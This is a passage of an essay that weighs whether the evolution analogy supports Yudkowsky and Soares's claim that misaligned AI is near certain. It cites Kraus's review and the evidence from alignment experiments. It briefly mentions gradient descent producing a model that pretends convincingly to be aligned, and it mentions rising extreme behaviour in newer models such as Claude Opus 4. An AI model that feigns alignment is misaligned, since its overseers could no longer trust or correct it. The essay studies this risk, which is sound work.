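The strong conclusion doesn't follow from the analogy. The inference fails when we check the similarities. Evolution had so little control over what people want largely because the genome is narrow and the feedback was sparse. AI developers don't have the first problem and have the second only in part. The rival analogies fit at least as well and suggest a mixed result.

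A bad argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. Yudkowsky and Soares have other reasons for theirs, such as that gradient descent could produce a model that pretends convincingly and that there would be no second try, but these need evidence from outside human evolution. Reviewing the book for Lawfare in 2025, Kraus judged its thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is. The experiments haven't settled it either, because developers have found many faults and reduced some of them but can't count the ones they have missed. The case for near certainty would become much stronger if faults grew harder to find or remove as models became more capable. The rise in extreme behaviour from earlier models to Claude Opus 4 is a small piece of evidence that they do.
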